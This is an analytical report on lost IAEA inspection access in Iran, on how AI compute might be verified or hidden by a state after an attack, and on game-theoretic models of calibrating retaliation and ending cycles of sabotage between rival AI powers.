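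In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran's ambassador had argued beforehand, in Najafi (2026), *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, that war had made safe access "materially impossible", that treaty law allows a state to suspend an obligation in such conditions, and that the IAEA had stopped inspecting first. He also said Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations. The IAEA holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

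Najafi's denial is hard to reconcile with a law whose title obliges the government to suspend cooperation. Danger does not explain Iran's refusals well either. In March and April 2026 Iran reported attacks on the site of its Bushehr power station, and satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor. Yet Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr in June and September, but not to the ten other facilities that the 2025 bombing had spared. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%, so a visit there reveals little of use to an enemy.

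Iran's fear of helping its enemies may still be sincere. In November it told the IAEA it would not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the programme, and insisted that nobody misuse what inspectors learn (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Western governments replied that no technical obstacle remained and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief said the country's leader had not authorised talks and the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

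### What inspectors can no longer see

| Subject | Before February 2021 | February 2021 to June 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium at declared plants | Regular checks | Regular checks | No checks since June 2025 |
| Centrifuge workshops | Monitoring | No visits under the 2015 deal; some cameras until 2022 | Nothing |
| Undeclared sites | Short-notice visits | No visits | No visits |
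| Plans for new facilities | Early notice | No early notice | No early notice |
| Bushehr power station | Inspections | Inspections | Inspections |

When Israel attacked, the IAEA had verified all but 8 of Iran's roughly 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. A year later, the agency could not give the stock's size, composition or location. Western officials believed that most of it had survived, but outsiders had to allow for a range of possibilities, from Iran being unable to dig the stock out to Iran having access to enough for ten bombs.

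Other gaps widen that range. The IAEA has never visited the new Isfahan plant and does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material. It also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has built since 2021. Until the bombing, inspectors could count the machines in declared plants, but not any spares Iran had put elsewhere.

### How lost access can lead to another attack

Suppose that a rival's best estimate is that a state needs 12 months to finish its project, and that the rival would be in serious danger if the true figure were under six. Let *q* be the chance of that, *H* the harm it would do the rival, *p* the chance that an attack would prevent it and *A* the cost of attacking. An attack looks worthwhile to the rival when

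$$p\,q\,H > A$$

The table assumes that *H* is 1,000, *A* is 100, and the errors in the estimate are normally distributed. The best estimate is 12 months in every row.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of under six months (*q*) | Value of an attack if *p* is 90% | Value of an attack if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 months | 7% | 60 | 33 |
| 6 months | 16% | 143 | 79 |

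In the last row, the rival has learned nothing alarming and is only less certain, but that is enough to justify an attack if it still knows where the targets are. The final column shows why a state might shut out inspectors anyway. If secrecy cuts the attack's chance of success to 50%, the attack's value falls below its cost of 100. Withdrawing access therefore protects a state only if hiding the targets deters the rival more than the added uncertainty provokes it.

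The bombing of June 2025 fits this account poorly. Inspectors were still measuring Iran's enriched uranium, and Israel was alarmed partly by the growth they had measured. Israel also claimed to have intelligence that Iran was working on a weapon, although the head of American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Iran's air defences and allies had also been weakened, which made an attack less risky.

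Alvira (2026) notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the strikes came soon after the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The board voted on 12 June, one day before the attack. Israel must have prepared such a large campaign long before then, so the vote was at most a convenient justification. The board's finding mainly concerned uranium traces at old undeclared sites rather than the inspections that Iran had cut in 2021.

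The attack of February 2026 fits better with the idea that shutting out inspectors makes another attack more likely. Inspectors had been without access to the bombed sites for eight months, and the IAEA had raised the issue of traffic at Isfahan three weeks earlier. But the opening strikes killed Iran's leader and hit command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields, which suggests aims well beyond the missing uranium. The renewed fighting that summer began with a dispute over ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Lost access probably made it harder for opponents of an attack to argue that Iran was under control, but neither war shows that it was decisive.

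### What an attacked state could hide about its AI

No treaty gives foreign inspectors access to AI projects. Most of what outsiders know comes from companies and satellite images. METR, a non-profit, tests frontier models under agreements with American developers and publishes estimates of the length of the tasks they can complete. California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, so anyone can test the models.

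| Source of information | Status | Could the attacked state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators such as METR | In use | Yes, by pressing companies to end their access |
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | In use, some under state law | Partly; Washington might classify details but cannot simply repeal a Californian law |
| Published model weights | In use | Only for new models |
| Satellite images | In use | No, though it can disguise buildings |
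| Chip location checks | Proposed as a general requirement | Yes, by disconnecting the chips |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposed | Perhaps, by using chips without them |
| International inspection | Proposed | Yes, by refusing entry |

Location checks would measure how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Hardware-enabled guarantees go further, using a secure component in or beside the chip to enforce a rule, such as a limit on how many chips may work together on one training run.

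An attack would make even honest location data hard to interpret. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 registered chips, and 30,000 stop reporting their location after a missile strike. Those chips may be destroyed, without power or running in a hidden building. Until someone counts the destroyed chips, a rival has to allow for up to 30,000 secret ones, much as Western governments have to allow for uranium that Iran may have moved from the Isfahan tunnels.

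Such gaps would grow faster in AI than in the nuclear case, because software can keep improving while inspectors are away. Suppose outsiders know only that a project's effective capacity (chips times efficiency) is growing by somewhere between 1.5 and 10 times a year. After six months without access, their highest estimate would be 2.6 times their lowest. After 18 months, about as long as Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites, it would be 17 times. Inspectors who return to a nuclear plant can still weigh the uranium, but copying a model leaves no missing material to measure, so AI inspectors would depend on the owner's logs.

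The information that AI companies publish today gives states little to bargain with. American companies publish test results for customers, regulators and the public, and no agreement entitles China to them. Washington could lawfully withhold the results, but Beijing might concede little to get them back, because they reveal more about how a finished model behaves than about how many chips are training the next one. Rivals would care much more about inspections of data centres, so an agreement to allow inspections would also give an attacked state something valuable to withdraw.

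### Terms that might survive an attack

An agreement could let inspectors report only whether a site had stayed within agreed limits, while detailed records of its layout, power supply and staff stayed in the host country under seal. The 2021 stopgap in Iran worked somewhat like this, but Iran could threaten to delete the footage, and the Karaj recordings did disappear. Storing encrypted copies abroad that open only with keys from both sides would protect the data from deletion, but the host could still withhold its key. None of these measures would stop an attacker from using its own spies and satellites.

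Negotiators could also forbid attacks on monitored sites. The IAEA's member states already declared in 1985 and 1990 resolutions that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law. Israel and the United States bombed inspected plants anyway, and justified it by denying that Iran's programme was peaceful.

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even after fighting in 1999 and 2025. But both have nuclear weapons, and neither has gone to war to end the other's programme. A similar agreement to protect monitored AI projects would be harder to keep, because a rival would see the project itself as the threat. It would also be hard to reconcile with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on states being free to sabotage a project that looks like a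 bid for dominance. The two are compatible only if protection ends once inspectors find a breach, which would give an attacked state a reason to keep inspectors from finding one.

A third state could also ignore the promise. Israel's prime minister said the June memorandum did not bind his country, although its text covered the allies of both sides. If China and the United States agreed not to attack each other's monitored data centres, a strike by someone else could still make either of them shut out inspectors.

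Access could return automatically after a fixed period without attacks, so that nobody had to negotiate what the host would get in return. Inspectors might begin at undamaged sites and then count surviving chips in a warehouse chosen by the host, which would reveal little to an enemy about where to aim. The IAEA has urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" of this kind. But the host can still refuse, and it can argue, as Iran does, that threats count as much as attacks. The peace that Iran and the United States announced on 14 June 2026 broke down after two weeks, so even a 14-day waiting period would have ended just as the strikes resumed.

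## Setting the size of the reply when signals can be wrong

Once inspectors have left, each government has to judge its rival from satellite images, intercepted messages and the damage to its own machines. Some of those judgements will be wrong. A faulty batch of chips may look like sabotage, and a limited strike may do more harm than the attacker intended. Game theorists call such errors noise. They have worked out how a single error can start a long series of retaliatory attacks, and how the size of each reply can prolong or shorten it.

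### How one mistake spreads

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two governments chooses whether to leave the other's AI project alone (cooperate) or sabotage it (defect), and they choose at the same time. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. A government always earns more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but over many rounds both earn more if they can keep each other cooperating.

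A player can try to do this with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes each earn 3 every round. But suppose A defects by mistake in round 2, perhaps because a hacking unit exceeded its orders.

| Round | A | B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
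| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They keep alternating between defecting and cooperating, and each averages 2.5 points a round. Each can honestly say it is only responding to the other, as Putin and Zelensky each did over the data-centre strikes. The same cycle occurs if A does nothing and B mistakes a broken machine for an attack.

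Another error changes the pattern again. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects instead, both have now defected, and they keep defecting for 1 each. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates, peace returns. An error during mutual defection restarts the alternation. When errors are equally likely in both directions, the players spend a quarter of a long game in each of the four combinations of moves, so each averages

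$$\frac{3+5+0+1}{4} = 2.25$$

Making errors rarer does not raise this average, because good and bad spells both last longer. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily rare errors make tit-for-tat do drastically worse.

The outcome is worse if all the errors are false alarms. If players sometimes imagine an attack but never overlook one, their errors can start a feud but never end one, so two such players end up defecting permanently and earning 1. Missed attacks have the opposite effect. Iran could not retaliate for Stuxnet while it took the broken centrifuges for ordinary failures.

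### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity. A generous tit-for-tat player answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives a defection with probability *g*. A rival may learn to exploit this, so *g* has an upper limit.

A rival could defect in every round. It would earn 5 whenever the generous player forgave it and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is no better than the 3 it could earn by cooperating as long as *g* is at most one half. But the rival can do better by alternating. When it defects just after cooperating, it always earns 5. When it cooperates just after defecting, it earns 3 if forgiven and 0 if not. Alternating is unprofitable only if

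$$\frac{5+3g}{2} \le 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g \le \frac{1}{3}$$

The table shows the effect of different levels of forgiveness when both players use the same level. In the third column, each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time. The last column leaves out errors.

| Chance of forgiving a defection | Average retaliations after one mistake | Average payoff with errors | Payoff to a rival that alternates |
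|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited, until another error | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.91 | 2.65 |
| One third | 2 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| One half | 1 | 2.98 | 3.25 |

Forgiving just 10% of the time brings most of the benefit of forgiveness. A government that is unsure how far its rival would exploit its leniency can therefore forgive well under a third of apparent attacks and lose little. It also has to forgive unpredictably. If it announced that it would overlook every tenth act of sabotage, its rival would save its most damaging attack for the tenth.

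In contrite tit-for-tat, a player that has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it, and both players then go back to cooperating. In the example above, A would have cooperated in round 4 and ended the feud. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity and contrition using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective at restoring cooperation once the others had adapted.

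Contrition works only if a player knows it made the mistake. A government whose malicious code spread further than planned could accept a penalty for it. But if the rival mistakes a power failure for sabotage and retaliates, the accused government has nothing to be contrite about and will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Generosity works whether the error was in what a government did or in what its rival perceived.

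People seem to respond to generosity much as the simulated players do. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise reduced people's cooperation with a partner who followed strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect. But their participants were not responsible for a country's security, and a government would find it harder to explain why it had not responded to an attack.

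### When an exchange grows

In the prisoner's dilemma every defection does the same harm, but real governments also choose how hard to hit. Suppose that each side returns *k* times the harm it believes it has suffered, and that it overestimates that harm by a factor of *m*. Each reply is then *km* times as harmful as the blow before it, and after *n* replies the original harm *h* has become

$$h_n = (km)^n h$$

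The exchange grows if *km* is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less. Suppose both sides overestimate harm by a quarter, so *m* is 1.25. If each returns 20% more harm than it thinks it suffered, *km* is 1.5 and the sixth reply does about eleven times the harm of the original attack. If each returns only 70%, *km* is 0.875 and the sixth reply does less than half the original harm. Even if each returns exactly what it thinks it suffered, so that *k* is 1, the sixth reply does nearly four times the original harm.

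A shrinking exchange can still do a lot of harm. At 0.875, if it continued indefinitely, all the attacks together would do eight times the harm of the first. A threshold for replying would end it sooner. If the first attack does 100 units of harm and both sides ignore anything they judge to be under 60, the exchange stops after the sixth reply.

One side's restraint can make up for the other's excess, because each full round of retaliation multiplies the harm by the product of the two sides' factors. Against a rival that returns 1.5 times the harm it suffers, a government must keep its own factor, *km*, below two-thirds for the harm to shrink. If it overestimates harm by a quarter, it should return no more than about half of what it thinks it has lost.

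A series of overestimates can escalate a conflict sharply, even if errors usually cancel out. Suppose that two rival governments are each as likely to double the true harm in their estimates as to halve it, and that each replies with 90% of the harm it estimates. In a typical run of six replies, with three overestimates and three underestimates, the harm falls by almost half. But one run in 64 contains six overestimates, and the harm grows 34-fold. An unpredictable weapon can also do more harm than intended, which is a reason to avoid replying with self-spreading code.

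### The force experiment

Exchanges can grow even when both sides try to keep them equal. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's finger, and told each person to return exactly the force just received. Neither knew what the other had been told. A motor started each trial by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The force rose by an average of 38% a turn, for a total increase of 3.2 newtons after eight turns.

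A second experiment suggested why. Twelve people, tested alone, tried to reproduce a force on one of their own fingers. They pressed too hard when they pushed directly with the other hand, but were much more accurate when they controlled the force with a joystick. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the sensation of a person's own push and subtracts part of it, so the push feels about half as strong as the same force from outside.

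Governments do not judge damage by touch, so the 38% figure cannot be used to predict how fast a conflict between states would grow. They may have a similar bias for other reasons, since they see their own losses in more detail than the enemy's and know which of their own attacks they meant to be limited. An attacked government that wants an equal exchange should therefore aim to do less damage than it thinks it suffered, or get its damage estimate from people who were not harmed by the attack.

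### When a small reply fails to deter

Restraint has a price. An attacker that often escapes punishment will be deterred only if the punishment is heavier when it does come. Let *b* be the attacker's gain for each unit of harm it does, *p* the chance that the victim identifies it, and *s* the size of the reply relative to the true harm. The reply deters the attacker, without making the exchange grow, if

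$$\frac{b}{p} \le s < 1$$

Suppose an attacker gains half a unit for each unit of harm it causes, and the victim would identify it 70% of the time. Replies between 71% and 100% of the harm would then deter the attack without making the exchange grow. If the victim would identify the attacker only 40% of the time, deterrence requires replies of at least 125% of the harm. Replies that large make the exchange grow, because a rival that has suffered open retaliation knows whom to hit back.

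The problem is worst in a close race, where setting a rival back a month may be worth as much as gaining a month. If *b* is 1, no reply meets both conditions, however good the attribution. The victim can improve its position by keeping spare chips and clean backups, which lower *b* because sabotage then gains the attacker little.

### Retaliating when there are several suspects

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a government that faces several possible attackers and sees only an unreliable sign of whether one of them struck. It gains from punishing the guilty one and loses from punishing an innocent one. It can make three kinds of mistake:

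- It may raise a false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party in Michigan.
- It may miss an attack, as Iran missed Stuxnet.
- It may blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 the Pentagon attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where they seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

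When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less, so the others attack more often too. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. A government that watches only its main AI rival would make it easier for every other state to avoid blame.

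Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence in this model, because the defender can retaliate more confidently. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender can tell who made them, but it can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked it. There is an equal chance that Israel, Saudi Arabia or neither has an opportunity to attack.

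| | Before better detection | After better detection |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks | One third missed, two thirds look Israeli | Two thirds look Israeli, one third look Saudi |
| Saudi attacks | One third missed, one third look Israeli, one third look Saudi | The same |
| Israel attacks when it has the chance | 80% of the time | Always |
| Saudi Arabia attacks when it has the chance | 50% of the time | Always |
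| Iran retaliates | After any attack it detects | Never |

At first only Saudi attacks look Saudi, so Iran can punish them with confidence. Better sensors then detect the Israeli attacks that Iran used to miss, but wrongly identify them as Saudi. If nobody changed their behaviour, an attack that looked Saudi would have only a 38% chance of being Saudi, and Iran would stop retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia would then attack at every opportunity. Some of its attacks would look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack really was Israeli would fall from 76% to 62%, and it would stop punishing Israel as well.

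An AI developer could make the same mistake by installing monitors that catch every corrupted training run but don't show who corrupted it. More conclusive evidence can also lead to more attacks. In another example, the United States learns that some North Korean attacks contain a distinctive piece of code. It then doubts apparent attacks that lack the code and retaliates for them half as often as before. North Korea responds by attacking in a third of cases rather than a quarter.

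The model's results on the size of the reply conflict with the growth condition. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender will be tempted to use the milder one when it is unsure. But the game ends when the defender retaliates, so it leaves out the danger that a heavy reply will provoke a heavier one. The model is therefore a better guide to dealing with a weak attacker than with a nuclear power.

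Its findings on commitment are more useful. A defender that can commit in advance should threaten to retaliate more often than it would later want to, but not necessarily after every sign of attack. When the evidence is especially ambiguous, it may do better to threaten less. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three scholars recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. They would also direct the extra threats at the adversaries most likely to be deterred, who may not be the most aggressive.

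A government also has to make its ability to retaliate known. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a government can sometimes deter an attacker by hinting at this ability, even though the attacker cannot check the hint.

### Why conflicts stop

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models players who, unlike tit-for-tat players, consider what they can infer about each other from a long feud. Each side thinks the other may be irreconcilably hostile but probably is not, and each occasionally mistakes a peaceful act for an aggressive one. The people in charge change over time, and they see the latest hostile act but not how the conflict began.

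At first, a hostile act is strong evidence of a hostile rival, so the side that sees it replies with hostility, and the conflict feeds itself. As time passes, it becomes more likely that a mistake has started a conflict somewhere along the way. Let *μ* be the initial chance that the rival is irreconcilable and *e* the chance of a misreading in each period. A leader who sees hostility *t* periods after the last fresh start should put the chance of an irreconcilable rival at

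$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu}{\mu + (1-\mu)\left[1-(1-e)^t\right]}$$

Suppose the initial chance that the rival is irreconcilable (*μ*) is 10%, the chance of a misreading in each period (*e*) is 5%, and leaders will risk a peaceful gesture once their updated estimate (*μ<sub>t</sub>*) falls below 20%. A hostile act in the first period raises the estimate to 69%. After five periods, hostility implies only a 33% chance that the rival is irreconcilable. After twelve, it implies 19%, so the leader tries cooperation. If the rival is not irreconcilable, peace returns until the next misreading.

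Rarer misreadings can make a conflict last longer. If *e* were 1% and the other numbers stayed the same, leaders would wait until the 59th period to try cooperation, because they would be surer that hostility was deliberate. Two AI powers with excellent intelligence might rarely start a conflict by mistake, but when they did, they might find it harder to believe it was a mistake.

The cycle also depends on nobody knowing who started it. If one side learned that the conflict began when its rival misread one of its acts, it would know that the rival's hostility wasn't evidence about the rival's nature, and it could offer peace at once. This is another reason to keep records of military orders and old training logs.

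Acemoglu and Wolitzky's most doubtful assumption for AI is that each side wants to attack only if it expects to be attacked. They note that if the players faced a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side gains by attacking a peaceful rival, the only equilibrium would be permanent conflict. Their model could fit two governments that fear each other's superintelligence but do not want to dominate, but not two that would each sabotage even a harmless rival to win the race.

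### If one side may win outright

Players in a repeated game have a reason to cooperate if they don't know when the game will end, because they want to protect their future earnings. Axelrod (2000) calls this the shadow of the future. An AI race might end suddenly if one side gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every field indefinitely.

The limit on forgiveness shows how much this matters. Let *d* be the chance that the victim will still be able to retaliate in the next round. A player that defects once gains 2 immediately and expects to lose 3*d*(1 − *g*) in the next round, so the limit becomes

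$$g \le 1 - \frac{2}{3d}$$

If *d* is 90%, a player can safely forgive 26% of defections. At 80% it can forgive 17%, and at two-thirds it can forgive none. Below two-thirds, even strict tit-for-tat does not deter an attack. Any promise of measured retaliation therefore gives little protection to a state that expects one more successful act of sabotage to settle the race.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a similar conclusion about promises. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use an overwhelming AI advantage to destroy their sovereignty. States normally have reason to keep their promises because they will deal with one another again, but a state with that advantage might no longer care how others treated it. Its intentions might also change once it had the power, so its good behaviour beforehand proves little.

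Their analysis suggests that mild retaliation may fail to reassure a rival. In their formal model, a state cannot prove that it is restrained by accepting a loss up front, because an aggressive state would accept the same loss to avoid being attacked before it was ready to dominate. Giving up revenge is a loss of this kind, so a rival could not tell from a mild response to sabotage whether a leading state was peaceful or stalling.

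A state's promise not to dominate others is believable if the state would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the chips' owner broke its promise. But the gains from domination may grow faster than whatever a state would agree to put at risk, and a dominant state might take the chips back.

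An imperfect signal may be more likely to prevent an attack by a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether America would abuse it. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units in a war and 1,000 if America dominated it. It prefers war only if it puts the chance of domination above 10%. A signal that lowered its estimate from 12% to 8% would prevent the attack.

### If the stakes keep changing

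The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that every round is worth the same. If the next round is worth more, a defector has more to lose from retaliation, so growing stakes can help keep the peace for a while. The threat of retaliation deters less when the stakes peak. If the next round is worth only half as much as this one, a player gains 2 by defecting now and loses at most 1.5 later, so it defects. If governments expect one decisive period, such as the start of fully automated AI research, threats of later retaliation will probably be weakest then.

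Changing stakes also make an equal reply hard to define. If a rival's effective computing capacity is growing tenfold a year, and the victim takes three months to identify the rival as the attacker and prepare a reply, a one-month delay then deprives the rival of about 1.8 times as much capacity as it would have on the day of the attack. A government that answers a one-month delay with another may think its reply is equal, while the rival sees an escalation because it measures the loss in computing capacity.

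### If waiting is dangerous

Forgiveness means accepting a loss and waiting to see what the rival does next. The race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which fear of a shared disaster slows nobody because the rival will deploy anyway, also shows when a state would refuse to wait. Let *I* be the cost of deploying a powerful AI first, *q* the chance that it is safe, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the state that comes second. Each state rushes to deploy once the prize exceeds

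$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\,q}$$

If *I* is 1, *q* is 85% and the loser gets nothing, a prize of 1.2 is enough for a state to deploy. But if each side would lose 100 in a disaster, the winner can expect to gain from deploying only when the prize exceeds 18.8. Between these figures, in what the paper calls the "suicide region", a state deploys at an expected loss because it expects to do even worse if its rival goes first.

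In this region a government would see little point in a measured reply to sabotage, because it could lose everything while it held back. Moral confidence makes the problem worse. With the same numbers, a state that thought its own AI just one percentage point more likely to be safe than its rival's would be willing to deploy first, however small the prize.

Sharing the prize makes waiting more attractive. If the second state received a quarter of it, the threshold would double to 2.4, and would rise without limit as the share approached a half. Monitoring alone would help less, because although it would calm the race while both sides could see that neither was close, it could set off a sprint when one neared the finish. Forgiving the same act of sabotage might therefore be safe early in a race but very dangerous near the end.

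These results assume that second place is nearly worthless and that there are only two players. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) considers an agent that wants to survive and cannot be sure who else is watching. In one example, striking a known aggressor is the better choice if nobody else acts. If the chance that an unseen party will act is above about 45%, another course can be better, depending on what the agent believes about that party. Over a longer future, this threshold falls to a few per cent. Great powers know far more about one another than Dam's agents do, but a government deciding whether to strike a rival's data centres should still ask what a third country, or an undiscovered project, would do next.

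### Rules for the size of a reply

The models support several rules, each under particular conditions.

| Rule | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|
| Do less harm than the attack did | The attacker gained less than the victim lost, and the victim can usually identify it |
| Let a few apparent attacks pass, unpredictably | Both sides expect more rounds, and no single loss is decisive |
| Accept one proportionate reply after a mistake of one's own | The state knows that it made the mistake, and the rival stops after one reply |
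| Retaliate firmly on clear evidence and hold back when it is ambiguous | The government decided this in advance and can keep to it in a crisis |
| Try cooperation again after a long exchange | The rival would rather have peace than attack a peaceful opponent |
| Choose means with predictable effects | A reply of this kind is ready when the government needs it |

Baliga and colleagues' argument for heavier weapons applies only if the attacker cannot hit back hard. Between the United States and China, a reply that leads to a larger counter-attack could do far more damage than the sabotage it was meant to deter.

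A government can allow for errors in its damage estimate by basing its reply on the lowest credible figure. Suppose engineers put the loss from a corrupted training run between 60 and 100 units, and the attacker's identity is certain. If the government returns 70% of the lower figure, it inflicts 42 units, which is between 42% and 70% of the true harm. Even if the rival then returns 1.25 times what it suffers, the exchange shrinks. But if the attacker gained 60 units from the sabotage, it is still 18 units ahead. The government would have to remove that gain without a larger reply, for example by restoring the lost work from backups or moving the run to spare machines.

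## Ending the exchange

A government can calibrate its retaliation carefully and still be attacked again, because the other side also has to decide to stop. Iran and its enemies have decided to stop several times since 2024. Iran's exchanges with Israel in April and October 2024 and the war of June 2025 each ended within a month. The 2026 war led to a ceasefire and a signed memorandum, but fighting then resumed.

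### Four exchanges with Iran

| | April 2024 | October 2024 | June 2025 | February to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Iran was answering | The killing of generals in Damascus | The killing of Hamas and Hezbollah leaders and an Iranian general | American bombing of three nuclear sites | The killing of Ali Khamenei and attacks across Iran |
| Warning | Days, through neighbouring states | Little or none | Hours, through Qatar | Public threats against American bases |
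| Weapons | About 300 drones and missiles | About 180 ballistic missiles | 14 missiles | Waves of missiles and drones; closure of the Strait of Hormuz |
| Harm | One child badly hurt, light damage to an air base | One Palestinian killed, several hits on air bases | Nobody hurt, a communications dome damaged | Attacks on Israel, American bases and Arab states; shipping almost stopped |
| Iran's public claim | The matter was concluded | It had finished unless Israel replied | It had fired as many missiles as America had dropped bombs | It was defending itself |
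| The other side's next step | One small strike, which Israel did not claim | Air strikes on about 20 military sites | A ceasefire | A ceasefire in April, a memorandum in June, new strikes within two weeks |

In April 2024 Iran's mission to the United Nations declared the matter concluded while the drones Iran had launched at Israel were still in the air. Israel and its partners shot down nearly everything Iran launched, and President Joe Biden reportedly urged Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "take the win". On 19 April Israel hit an air-defence radar near Isfahan, in the region that contains the Natanz enrichment plant, and said nothing officially. Iran's foreign minister compared the weapons to toys. Israel had shown that it could reach Iran's most sensitive sites, and Iran did not have to admit to any loss.

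Israel replied more heavily in October. It waited 25 days, and under American pressure it left oil and nuclear production sites alone. According to the news site Axios, it used intermediaries to tell Iran beforehand roughly what it would hit. The bombing killed four soldiers and a civilian, by Iran's count, and destroyed air defences and equipment for making missile fuel. Khamenei said that Iranians should neither exaggerate the attack nor play it down. Other officials promised revenge, but Iran did not attack again that year. The loss of its air defences made another round of strikes more dangerous for Iran and made it easier for Israel to bomb the nuclear sites eight months later.

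Before Iran fired at Al Udeid in June 2025, American forces had moved most of their aircraft out and Qatar had closed its airspace. President Trump thanked Iran for the early notice. Hours later he announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel, to begin about six hours after his post. Full Fact's *What do we know about the Israel-Iran ceasefire timeline* (2025) describes confusion over the details and accusations by each side that the other had broken the truce. The ceasefire held after Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home.

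Iran's strike on Al Udeid, which answered the US bombing of its nuclear sites, was its only reply to an attack on strategic technology alone. Its two attacks in 2024 answered killings. Its missile attacks on Israel in June 2025 answered both, since Israel had attacked scientists and commanders as well as nuclear sites. Its reply in 2026 also answered both. The Al Udeid strike was the mildest of the four, but this does not show that Iran cared less about its programme than about its generals, because by then it had been under Israeli bombardment for ten days and had strong reason to keep the United States from bombing again.

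### Why those exchanges stopped, and why war returned

In the exchanges that ended quickly, Iran's replies were easy for Iranians to see and did little harm, and the two sides passed messages through a third party. Both could claim success, and neither expected to gain much from another round.

Iran did not fully control how much harm its April 2024 attack on Israel did. If Israel had shot down half the ballistic missiles instead of nearly all, it would probably have retaliated much more heavily. Few data centres have air defences as good as Israel's, so a government that copied the attack against one could do far more damage than it meant to.

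A limited reply could not settle the war that began in February 2026. The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States said they wanted to bring about regime change in Iran as well as hit its nuclear and missile programmes. Leaders who think an enemy means to overthrow them have little reason to send a mild signal and wait. Limited replies worked again for a time after the ceasefire. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes a familiar cycle in which Iran hit a commercial ship, the United States made a limited strike in return, and Iran attacked one of America's Gulf allies. *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that one such round in late June ended when both sides agreed to halt before new talks. The cycle became a bombing campaign in July, when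 the United States struck on a second consecutive night and hit 90 targets.

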